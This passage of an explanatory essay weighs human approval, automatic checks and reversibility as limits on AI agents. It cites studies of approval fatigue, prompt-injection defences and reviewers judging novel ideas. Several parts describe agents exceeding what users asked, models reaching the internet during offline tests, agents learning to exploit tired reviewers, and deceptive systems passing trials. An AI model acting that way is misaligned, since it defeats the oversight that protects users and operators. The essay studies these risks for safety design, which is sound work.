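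A designer could partly answer this objection by using the penalty only to decide when to ask a person. The agent would then ask before taking a useful action with a large impact, instead of forgoing it. But someone would still have to estimate what the agent could achieve on each of the other goals, which is much harder in a company's computer system than in a grid world.

### When asking is worthwhile

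Asking about a dangerous action helps only if the reviewer would stop it. A developer can compare the benefit and cost of a single question like this. Ask if

p × H × c > D + (1 − p) × b × V

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, H is the harm it would do, and c is the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action. D is the loss from the delay and from the use of the reviewer's attention, b is the chance that the reviewer wrongly blocks a good action, and V is the value of a good action. Both b and V may be larger for unusual good ideas, if reviewers fail to recognise them.

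Suppose an agent wants to update a live website, with a 2% chance of causing an outage that would cost $20,000. A reviewer who catches half of all bad updates prevents $200 of expected harm. The wait and the reviewer's time cost $30. The reviewer also blocks 5% of good updates, each worth $500, for an expected loss of about $25. Asking for approval therefore costs about $55 in total and is clearly worthwhile. It would only break even if the reviewer caught 13.6% of bad updates.

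In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses simpler penalties for a coding agent, with 50 for letting a catastrophic action through and 1 for asking about any action. With a perfect reviewer, the agent should ask whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 50. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of catastrophic actions, the threshold rises to about 15%. The agent should therefore ask a less reliable reviewer fewer questions, about actions that are more likely to be harmful.

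Estimating p is difficult, partly because people disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had three language models label 125 deliberately difficult actions, playing a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who was strict about company rules. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers may disagree more or less than these models did, but a company's rules will probably depend on who writes them.

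### How many dangerous commands people catch

In the August 2026 study that compared Anthropic's paid testers with auto mode, the 1,053 testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Each tester saw one such command while coding in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it had allowed. These totals imply that neither auto mode nor a person stopped the other 110. If a person had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, the number of commands stopped would therefore have risen from 937 to 943.

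Testers also got worse at catching dangerous commands as they answered more prompts. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This decline is often called approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on.

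Customers rejected 39% of plans and 3% of single prompts, which suggests that people think harder about a plan, which they can compare with what they wanted. But they may reject a plan for being slow, ugly or beside the point, so the figure doesn't show that they would catch 39% of dangerous plans.

Many users avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed tools such as Python that can run almost anything. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% had switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore find that many actions run without it.

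Anthropic also reports that customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (code changes submitted for merging). Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Anthropic sells the product, and neither of these comparisons is randomised. Customers chose which mode to use, so those who picked auto mode may already have been more productive or had safer work to do. The experiment with testers is stronger evidence, because people and the check were tested on the same commands. But the testers' own projects weren't at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers usually are. That could explain some of the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but probably not most of it.

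The check does worse on less obvious cases. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite its history.

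The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It uses two stages to keep this figure low. A fast filter blocks anything suspicious, including 8.5% of ordinary actions, and a slower review then releases most of those. The review also releases some dangerous actions, so the check misses 17% of them instead of the 6.6% missed by the filter alone. The agent has to ask a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A developer who cared less about interruptions could use only the fast filter.

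Another test is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, made 720 such attempts against recent Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves.

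Responding to Anthropic's article, the programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He gives the example of a software package with instructions for users to run a second package before testing. The second package steals all the data it can reach, and he can't see how any version of auto mode would stop this.

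### Three arrangements for 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent's work involves 10 plans and 1,000 actions. Twenty of the actions are irreversible, and one of those would do $10,000 of damage. A reviewer's time costs $1 a minute. The reviewer takes 15 seconds to read an ordinary approval prompt, one minute to review an irreversible action and five minutes to review a plan.

The table uses Anthropic's figures where they exist. A person who answers 1,000 prompts catches 5% of dangerous actions, and a person who answers 30 catches 17%. The automatic check catches 83% but blocks four good actions. Each of those blocks costs $1 while the agent finds another way.

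| Arrangement | Questions to a person | Chance of stopping the dangerous action | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 1,000 | 5% | $250 | $500 | $250 |
| Automatic check only | 0 | 83% | $4 | $8,300 | $8,296 |
| A person approves plans and irreversible steps | 30 | 17% | $70 | $1,700 | $1,630 |
| Automatic check, then the same 30 approvals | 30 | 84% | $74 | $8,388 | $8,314 |

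Asking a person to approve about 30 actions instead of 1,000 takes less of their time and prevents more harm. The automatic check does better than either, but that result depends heavily on the 17% figure, which comes from ordinary command prompts. A person might be far more careful with a step marked as irreversible, which Anthropic's experiment didn't measure. To match the check, the person would have to catch about 84% of dangerous steps.

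The last row assumes that the person catches only 5% of what the check misses, because testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode had allowed. At that rate, adding the person to the check gains $18, but it would gain about $8,700 if the dangerous action did $1 million of damage. This supports Anthropic's advice that users should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Approving plans also lets users stop work they don't want before the agent spends hours on it, a benefit the table leaves out.

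### Completion with a limited number of interventions

A developer can also measure how much an agent achieves when people have time for only a few approvals. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose task completion with at most k interventions:

completion at k = (tasks completed with k or fewer interventions) / (all tasks)

Suppose an agent can complete eight of ten tasks, and those eight require 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 12 approvals. It completes 30% of the tasks if nobody is available to approve anything, 50% with at most one approval per task, 60% with at most two, and 80% with no limit. Limiting the agent to two approvals per task therefore reduces its capability from 80% of tasks to 60%.

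Kolluri and colleagues used this measure to compare defences against prompt injection. Their method labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. An agent that has read an untrusted email needs approval before taking a consequential action, but it can go ahead if it has seen only trusted data, because no outsider could have influenced its decision. A separate rule lets an agent send data to people who already have permission to read it.

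The table shows results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. All four agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini model.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no interventions | Total interventions on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48 |
| Approval only when the labels require it | 35.5% | 32 |
| FIDES, which keeps untrusted text out of the planner's sight | 50.1% | 19 |
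| Prudentia, which also plans around the rules | 59.1% | About 17 |

Prudentia, the researchers' own design, has the rules in advance, so it avoids reading untrusted text unless it has to. When it must read such text, it can ask the user to vouch for it once. If an email lists ten jobs to do, the user can approve the email instead of ten separate actions. This reduces interruptions but makes each answer more important, because a user who vouches for an email with a hidden malicious instruction has allowed everything that follows.

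With a newer model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many interventions as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%. Counting interventions only on completed tasks can make an agent seem to need fewer approvals than it does if it fails at the tasks that need the most, so completion at k is the better measure. In a second set of tests, on simulated websites, Prudentia needed no interventions and resisted every attack, but the user's tasks were very simple, such as posting a comment.

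These tests used no real reviewers. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would approve the necessary actions and stop the malicious ones, but Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do so. The labels also protect only against outside attackers, so an agent that misunderstands its user can still delete the wrong files while using only trusted data.

### Reviewers who tire and lose practice

If each question makes the reviewer less reliable, then asking about one action makes it more likely that a later dangerous one gets through. Turan built a simple model of this. The reviewer is perfect up to some capacity and then gets worse:

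reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (number of reviews beyond capacity), but never below 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is 60% reliable at the 45th review and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this decline to the 125 difficult actions. A language model scored each action for risk, and the agent asked the reviewer about those above a threshold. When the agent asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it asked about the riskiest 64%, 42% did. With a capacity of 50, the best share to ask about was 72%, which let through 22% of the dangerous actions instead of 39%.

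Turan says that this result follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about real people. The percentages are high partly because the actions were chosen to be hard to score. But Anthropic's testers did get worse as prompts accumulated, which is broadly consistent with the assumed decline. They also started at 17% rather than 100%, so the model probably overestimates how well a fresh reviewer performs. When someone uses the asking rule to set a limit, the burden on the reviewer's attention should include the harm that a tired reviewer will miss later.

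Showing reviewers more information may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants could watch every step and intervene, but 10 of 12 attempts at one task, working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, still ended in a wrong answer.

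The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The study had 12 participants, too few to reliably detect a modest improvement in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason to test a new review screen before relying on it.

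*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that oversight also wears down people's skills over months and years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the better an automatic system works, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when an emergency forces them to take over. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening to people who supervise AI agents. A programmer who approves an agent's code all day writes less code, and may gradually lose the ability to spot the agent's errors.

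They also warn of a feedback loop if developers train the agent on user approval as a sign of success. A tired user who approves any confident summary would then teach the agent to write confident summaries, and the agent would exploit its reviewer much as other systems exploit a flawed reward.

They suggest several remedies. Reviewers can write down their own view before they see the agent's, regularly do the work without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. An agent can present a finished batch of related changes instead of asking about each one. The person who approves an action should not benefit from its approval.

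One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine's user only has to judge a page, while an agent's user has to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. They partly agree, but say that no screen design can prevent fatigue over a long shift. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from users' own accounts, so the size of the effect on people who supervise agents is uncertain. The remedies also take up working time, which should count against any rule that depends on skilled reviewers.

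### An agent that asks when it is unsure

In the approaches described so far, the developer decides in advance when the agent must ask, but an agent could instead learn to recognise when it needs help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when this can work. Their agent makes a long series of decisions, any of which could cause irreparable harm, and can ask a mentor what the mentor would do. An agent with no mentor and no other knowledge has no reliable way to avoid disaster, because any untried action might turn out very well or disastrously, and it can only find out by trying.

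Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that can ask a mentor for help must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor would always avoid one. The agent can avoid this only if a limited number of examples is enough for it to learn how the mentor decides.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the theory to agents that must earn a high reward as well as avoid disaster. Their agent works as follows:

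1. It predicts what the mentor would do, based on earlier answers.
2. It looks for a similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action.
3. If it finds one, it takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor and remembers the answer.
4. It also asks at random now and then, to keep improving its predictions.

The main assumption is that advice carries over between similar situations. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, taking it in another must add no more risk than a constant times the difference between the two situations. The agent must also be able to measure that difference correctly, see its whole situation and know what general type of rule the mentor follows.

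Under these assumptions, as the number of decisions T grows, the share of decisions the agent asks about and its average loss of reward relative to the mentor both shrink towards zero. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of values needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million decisions would require about 32,000 questions if n were one and about 530,000 if n were ten. A real agent's situation would probably take far more than ten values to describe, so the theoretical agent would need help with almost every decision for a very long time.

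Plaut and colleagues say the method is not ready for practical use. They add that starting with a collection of past decisions could greatly reduce how many questions the agent asks. Recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is still unsolved, and an agent that misclassifies a new situation as familiar won't ask when it should.

Their guarantee also limits capability in the way critics object to. The agent never observes its reward and learns only from the mentor's answers, so it can become about as good as the mentor but can't discover anything better. Such an agent might suit a job where matching a skilled person's safety is enough. Finding better methods than the mentor's would require another way to learn, such as experiments in a place where mistakes can't do lasting harm.

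### Making actions reversible

A developer can often avoid the need for approval by making the action less dangerous. If a mistake is easy to undo, H in the asking rule is small, and a person can review the work afterwards. Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent edit files within its project without any check because users can inspect and reverse the changes with version control, which stores earlier versions of every file. An email system could hold an agent's messages for ten minutes before sending them, and a database could keep deleted records for a month.

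A sandbox is an environment where an agent can run commands without reaching anything outside. Inside it, the agent can try unusual ideas without a person approving each one. Willison prefers this to a check on every action. He wants to find a productive way to run agents without giving them access to data or tools that could do harm.

But useful work often needs such access. Anthropic calls its sandbox safe but laborious to maintain, since someone has to configure each new ability, and any task that requires the network breaks the isolation. An agent that repairs a live website must eventually change it. The developer can let the agent prepare and test the repair on a copy, then require a person's approval once, before the repair goes live. Asking once about a tested result interrupts the agent less than asking about every command, and gives the reviewer much more to judge by.

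Some harms, such as data leaks, cannot be undone, whatever the developer does, and a copy of a system may differ from the real one in a way that hides a fault. A reviewer's limited attention is best used on actions with these risks.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the duty, people must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and intervene in, override, reverse or disregard what it does. They must also stay alert to the tendency to trust a machine too much. These duties do not require a person to approve every action in advance.

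The EU amended the Act in 2026, postponing these obligations without changing them. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, they apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to high-risk systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover from August 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only delayed those demands.

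The evidence on approval suggests a different worry, that a company could formally meet the duty and gain little safety. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. An employee who approves hundreds of an agent's decisions a day can override any of them but may catch very few of the bad ones. An automatic check alone probably wouldn't satisfy the law, however many errors it caught, because the law requires people to be able to oversee the system. A firm that screens job applicants with an agent could let an automatic check handle routine steps and give its staff a few consequential decisions, such as rejections, with enough time to judge each one.

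## Getting a good but strange proposal past its reviewers

Fewer decisions and more time help a tired reviewer, but even an alert reviewer may reject a good proposal because it looks wrong. Critics of limits expect this to happen most often with the most valuable ideas. If they are right, a system that needs approval can never do much better than the people who approve its work.

### Whether approval caps a system at its reviewers' level

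According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Anyone who always knew where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Programmers who want to build a program that plays better than people therefore have to give up knowing its moves in advance, although they can be confident that it will win.

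A surprising move may simply be bad. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a system can search options that people find hard to think about and still be less competent than they are. How likely a surprising move is to be good depends on who made it. A player with a long record of winning probably saw something good that the reviewer missed, but a surprising move from a player who moves at random is probably a blunder.

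Vinge's principle alone doesn't show that requiring approval limits a system's capability, since a reviewer only has to judge a move, not predict it. Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that if people can fully understand what an AI's actions will do before it acts, the AI is much weaker than they are in that domain. His reason is that a plan people couldn't have made works because of something the system knows and they don't, so they can't trace all its effects from what they know. He concludes that no plan people can check is powerful enough for the job he cares about most, stopping anyone from building an AI that kills everyone.

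In his example, someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody knew then. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, the same problem should arise in any domain where people don't know all the rules, including human psychology.

But the medieval reader could build the machine and feel the cold air. A simple test can show that a design works even when a reviewer doesn't understand it, so Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger for plans that nobody can test before they take effect.

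### The verification gap

Paul Christiano agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's list but rejected this part. He argued that in almost every field of research and development, recognising a good solution is much easier than finding one. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new concept without being able to invent one. A buyer can run experiments to check whether a quantum computer works far more easily than they could build one.

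John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees in *My AI Model Delta Compared to Christiano*. He thinks most things in his house have faults that make his life worse and that he didn't notice when he bought them. For instance, a badly placed chair and screen make his neck sore hours later, and he has to work out why. He can't check for a fault if he doesn't know what to pay attention to, and he expects people who delegate research to AI to have the same problem.

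Wentworth also thinks a famous idea from computer science has misled people. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku. Most experts believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. But that belief only covers problems whose solutions are easy to check, and Wentworth says most real problems aren't in NP.

Some commenters replied that Wentworth was attacking a different claim, since he may overlook his chair's faults but would find it even harder to build a better chair. The reply is fair to Christiano, but it doesn't settle whether approval works. A reviewer who could never have written a proposal, and who misses a fatal flaw in it half the time, has a large verification gap but is still an unreliable safeguard. Wentworth answers that delegation is unsafe if survival depends on even one property that is hard to verify.

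The disagreement is wider when a system may be trying to deceive its reviewers. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem contained an honest mistake, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. A system trying to fool its reviewers could hide a mistake more carefully. Christiano accepts that someone could design computer hardware that seems useful and isn't, but thinks this is much harder than making hardware that works. He also thinks it is easier to recognise a good argument that the hardware is useless than to design the deception.

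*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* compares Yudkowsky's claim with current systems. Its author found that models in April 2026 were much better than the author at security research, but that the author would have understood almost everything they did if they had narrated it. Much of their advantage came from speed and persistence, which don't make individual steps hard to follow. A commenter defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that people might need months or years to understand a design for advanced nanotechnology, and might not have that long. The author also notes that Christiano and others see less dramatic ways for a constrained AI to reduce risk. If they are right, plans that people can check may be powerful enough.

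The two sides are mostly right about different kinds of task:

| Proposal | What a reviewer can check before approving it | Chance of recognising a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step, using a computer | Very high |
| Computer program | How it behaves in tests, but not every hidden fault | High for ordinary use |
| Move in Go or chess | The next several moves | Fair, given time |
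| Research idea | Whether it sounds plausible | Low until somebody tries it |
| Plan that people can try only once | The reasoning behind it | Low, especially if the system may be deceptive |

### What experts made of Move 37

Go falls in the middle of that table, and the reaction to AlphaGo's Move 37 shows why. Filan describes video of the match in which Lee Sedol returns from a break, sees the move and starts thinking hard about it, with no sign that he considers it a mistake. The commentators called it unusual but seemed to begin to understand it once they saw it. This is compatible with the report that they couldn't begin to evaluate the move because, by Filan's description, the experts didn't think it was a blunder but also didn't see why it should be the best move.

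These experts would therefore probably have let the move through if told to block only what they could show to be bad, but would have stopped it if told to approve only what they could see was best. The first instruction also lets through bad moves whose flaws reviewers can't find, so it suits decisions where a mistake does little harm.

David Lindner, Filan's guest, expected that a judge trained on human play would give the move a low value. Filan agreed that a strong amateur would do so, but thought a top professional in 2016 might have valued it highly. Lindner suggested that a team of experts could debate such a move before scoring it. That might be enough for a program to learn the move under MONA, the training method that relies on an overseer's approval.

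Filan thinks a better example of the problem is the computer openings that make sense to people only after about ten more moves. An expert sees the first move and thinks of a reply that seems to refute it, but the program answers with something the expert hadn't considered. After this happens two or three times, the expert realises that the opening move was sound.

A reviewer can use the same procedure on purpose. They state their best objection, the system answers it, and they continue until one side has no reply. In Go this takes a few minutes and changes nothing on the real board. It works less well when the answers are predictions about the world that the reviewer can't check.

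### How experts judge new ideas

Evidence from scientific grant review suggests that reviewers can be too harsh on new ideas. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned proposals to reviewers, producing 2,130 pairings. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own speciality, so choosing the most expert reviewer doesn't guarantee a generous score. The study didn't measure how the proposed research turned out, so the novel proposals may have deserved some of the penalty.

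Studies of AI-generated ideas have found the opposite error. In one experiment, experts rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the AI process drew on extensive sampling, while each person contributed one idea. To test whether the ideas worked, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 of them to experienced researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Other experts scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

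| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects this difference could be chance. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. The separate group who reviewed the finished projects could see the results, and criticised some methods for barely beating a simple alternative or using too much computation. Some AI proposals had also promised studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Leaving out those six projects didn't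 change the conclusion.

The most useful result for designing an approval rule is that reviewers' scores before and after the ideas were tested were only weakly related. For AI ideas, higher excitement scores beforehand went with somewhat lower ones afterwards. A funder who picked the highest-scoring ideas would probably have done little better than one who picked at random. The ideas were all ways of prompting language models, and the AI ones came from a 2024 model. Newer systems may propose ideas that hold up better, but reviewers wouldn't necessarily be better at telling which ones will.

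These studies suggest that experts judge unfamiliar ideas poorly from a written description, and can either overrate or underrate them.

Replacing the experts with AI reviewers doesn't obviously help. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), reviews written by language models focus too much on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tested ten automatic novelty checks on 45 AI-generated ideas that later papers carried out. Human annotators judged 28 new at the time and 17 already done. One check rejected 27 of the 28 new ideas, and another rejected 24. Two others rejected none of the 45, not even the 17 old ones. The researchers had chosen some of these ideas because a check had rejected them, so the error rates would be lower in ordinary use. But a company that lets such a check discard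 ideas before a person sees them could lose many good ones.

A measure of success can also be biased against strange ideas. *HindSight* (2026) scores AI-generated ideas by whether they match papers published later, and finds that ideas an AI judge rated more novel were less likely to match. This suggests that the judge overrates ideas that merely sound new. But an idea that no person would have had is also unlikely to appear in a paper soon afterwards, so the ideas that critics want to protect would score poorly on this test.

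### Results that a machine can check

A developer can avoid these problems if a computer can check the result. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's construction completely new.

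The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument against the rules of logic. Lean accepts any valid step, however strange, so nobody had to decide in advance whether the construction looked promising. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the conjecture they meant, but that is far easier than following the proof.

Requiring a machine-checked proof therefore removes almost none of the strange ideas. But it does exclude correct arguments that the system can't yet formalize, and formalizing the others takes extra work.

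Most proposals have no such check, because nobody can state exactly what would make them good. Wentworth gives the example of choosing a refrigerator. An AI could give him a valid proof that one refrigerator best serves his long-term values, but he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about those values were right. Software can be partly checked. A developer can prove that a program meets a written specification, but the proof doesn't cover requirements the specification leaves out, and writing a complete specification is often about as hard as writing the program.

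### Explanations that reviewers can follow

When no machine can check a proposal, the system can try to explain it, but training a model to give explanations that people can follow may reduce its capability. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained models to solve school mathematics problems. Rewarding only correct answers made the written solutions harder for people to check. When the training also rewarded solutions that a smaller model could verify, people checked them more accurately, but the model's accuracy rose only about half as much as it did when correct answers alone were rewarded.

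This loss is smaller if the model can solve a problem in its own way first and explain it afterwards. But the explanation may then leave out the real reason for the answer.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a deceptive version of the model to write wrong solutions that the smaller model would accept. As training continued, people got worse at spotting its errors. A convincing explanation is therefore good evidence only if the developer has some other reason to think the system is trying to be accurate.

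People can learn some superhuman ideas. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo. They kept concepts that were rare in human games and that another program could learn from a few examples. Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles.

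Only four players took part, so practice or luck could explain part of their improvement. The researchers also discarded concepts that the other program couldn't learn, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's skill would be impossible to teach. The players were among the best in the world, and an ordinary reviewer might have learned less.

A correct proposal can still be a bad one if people have to carry on from it without understanding it. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) compared the best chess move according to the engine Stockfish with the move that led to the best results when a player of a given strength continued the game. In simulations, weak players won over two percentage points more often with the second kind of move. For very strong players, the difference was only about 0.3 points.

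They then had 20 people play 600 games from positions where the simulations predicted a large difference. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the move that suited their level, while stronger players did about equally well after either move. So a reviewer may be right to reject an engine's brilliant move because the team couldn't follow it up. In that case, the loss comes from not letting the system continue, and accepting the move wouldn't recover it.

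### Cheap trials before full approval

If experts can't tell from a description whether an idea will work, a small test may be a better way to find out. In Si's study, carrying out an idea cost about $2,660 on average in researcher pay, plus computing expenses, and reviewing each finished project cost about $210. A company could afford to try many ideas at that price, though testing one in medicine or engineering can cost millions.

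In an invented example, a chemicals firm's system proposes 100 unusual processes a year. Four would earn $500,000 each, and the rest would earn nothing. Fully developing any one process costs $50,000. The firm's experts approve half of the good processes and a fifth of the bad ones from the written proposals. A laboratory trial costs $2,000 and passes 90% of the good processes and 5% of the bad ones, whether or not the experts approved them.

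| Rule | Good processes developed | Bad processes developed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop everything | 4 | 96 | −$3,000,000 |
| Develop what the experts approve | 2 | 19.2 | −$60,000 |
| Try what the experts approve, then develop what passes | 1.8 | 1.0 | About $720,000 |
| Try everything, then develop what passes | 3.6 | 4.8 | $1,180,000 |

The experts are better than chance, but good processes are so rare that most of what they approve is still bad. Having them screen ideas first saves money on trials but rejects half of the good processes, so it is worthwhile only when a trial costs more than about $7,800. Below that price, the firm should ask its experts whether a trial is safe to run, not whether the idea is promising. Safety is also easier to judge for someone who doesn't understand why the process might work.

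Trials can also mislead. Some ideas may work only at full scale and fail in the laboratory. Others succeed at first and turn out badly years later, and a commenter on Wentworth's article gives hydrogenated vegetable oil as an example. A strategically aware system might behave well in a trial because it recognises that it is being tested, and Yudkowsky warns that such a system can deceive its overseers by choosing what they see. Starting small and expanding in stages limits the damage from the first two problems, but it helps less against a system that waits to misbehave until the stakes are high.

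### When nothing can be checked first

Suppose a regulator has one night to stop a run on a country's banks, and an AI system proposes a plan that none of the regulator's economists would have considered. No computer can prove that the plan will work, because that depends on how millions of people will react, and there is no time for a trial. Compared with the usual response, the plan will save $1 billion more if it works and cost $9 billion more if it fails.

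The regulator should approve the plan only if it is more than 90% likely to work. The economists' opinion probably can't justify that much confidence in something so unfamiliar, but the system's record might. If the system's last 29 similar proposals had all succeeded, the regulator could be about 95% confident that its success rate was above 90%. However, that record would have to come from cases people could test, such as simulations or small local problems, and the system might do worse in a national crisis. KataGo also had an excellent record until someone trained an opponent to exploit its blind spot.

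Without such a record, the regulator should refuse the plan, even though it may be brilliant. Yudkowsky's argument holds in this case, and requiring approval reduces capability most here. The total loss depends on how many of a system's best ideas people can't check before acting on them. People can prove, build or try most of those in science and engineering first. The regulator can also keep the rejected plan and test it in simulations after the crisis, which would give reviewers some evidence before the next one.

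## Checking a limit once it is in force

People can collect some evidence, such as a record of rejected plans, only after they have set a limit. The first setting is partly a guess because nobody knows exactly how a system and its users will respond to it, but good records let the developer correct that setting.

### What to record

The developer needs to know how often the system hits the limit, what the limit blocks, and how much of the blocked work would have been good. The developer can learn the first two from logs that record each blocked action or unfinished run with enough context for someone to resume it. Learning the third takes an experiment, because nobody can tell from an unfinished run how it would have ended.

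Suppose a cap stops 400 of an agent's 10,000 runs each month. The developer picks 50 of the 400 at random and lets them continue without the cap, on a copy of the system where mistakes do no damage. If 12 of them end with a more useful result, the cap makes the result less useful in about 96 runs a month, with a plausible range of 50 to 140. If the agent does something harmful in two of them, the cap prevents about 16 harmful runs a month, with a plausible range of 2 to 55. Harm is usually rarer than lost usefulness, so the developer will need more time to estimate how much harm the cap prevents.

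Users get around limits too. They may split one long job into several short ones, move work to another tool or, as many of Anthropic's customers did, turn off the approval prompts. The limit then seems to reduce capability very little, because the work it would have blocked no longer appears in the logs. A sudden fall in the number of long jobs is a reason to ask users how they now do that work.

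A developer may also look for a system's workarounds in the wrong places. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which models had reached the internet during tests meant to be offline. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a connection was possible, but missed a set that also had one. It found that set weeks later, while preparing transcripts for METR, and the set contained another incident. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no further case of similar severity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. But Claude is Anthropic's own model, so it could have missed incidents because of a blind spot it shares with the models under investigation.

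### Too tight or too loose

An absence of accidents doesn't show that a limit is right. The limit may be preventing them, or there may have been none to prevent. Other records are more informative:

| Record | Sign that the limit is too tight | Sign that it is too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled runs that the limit stopped | Most would have ended well | Many would have done harm, and similar runs just inside the limit do harm too |
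| Blocked actions | Reviewers later judge nearly all of them harmless | Harmful actions keep turning up among the allowed ones |
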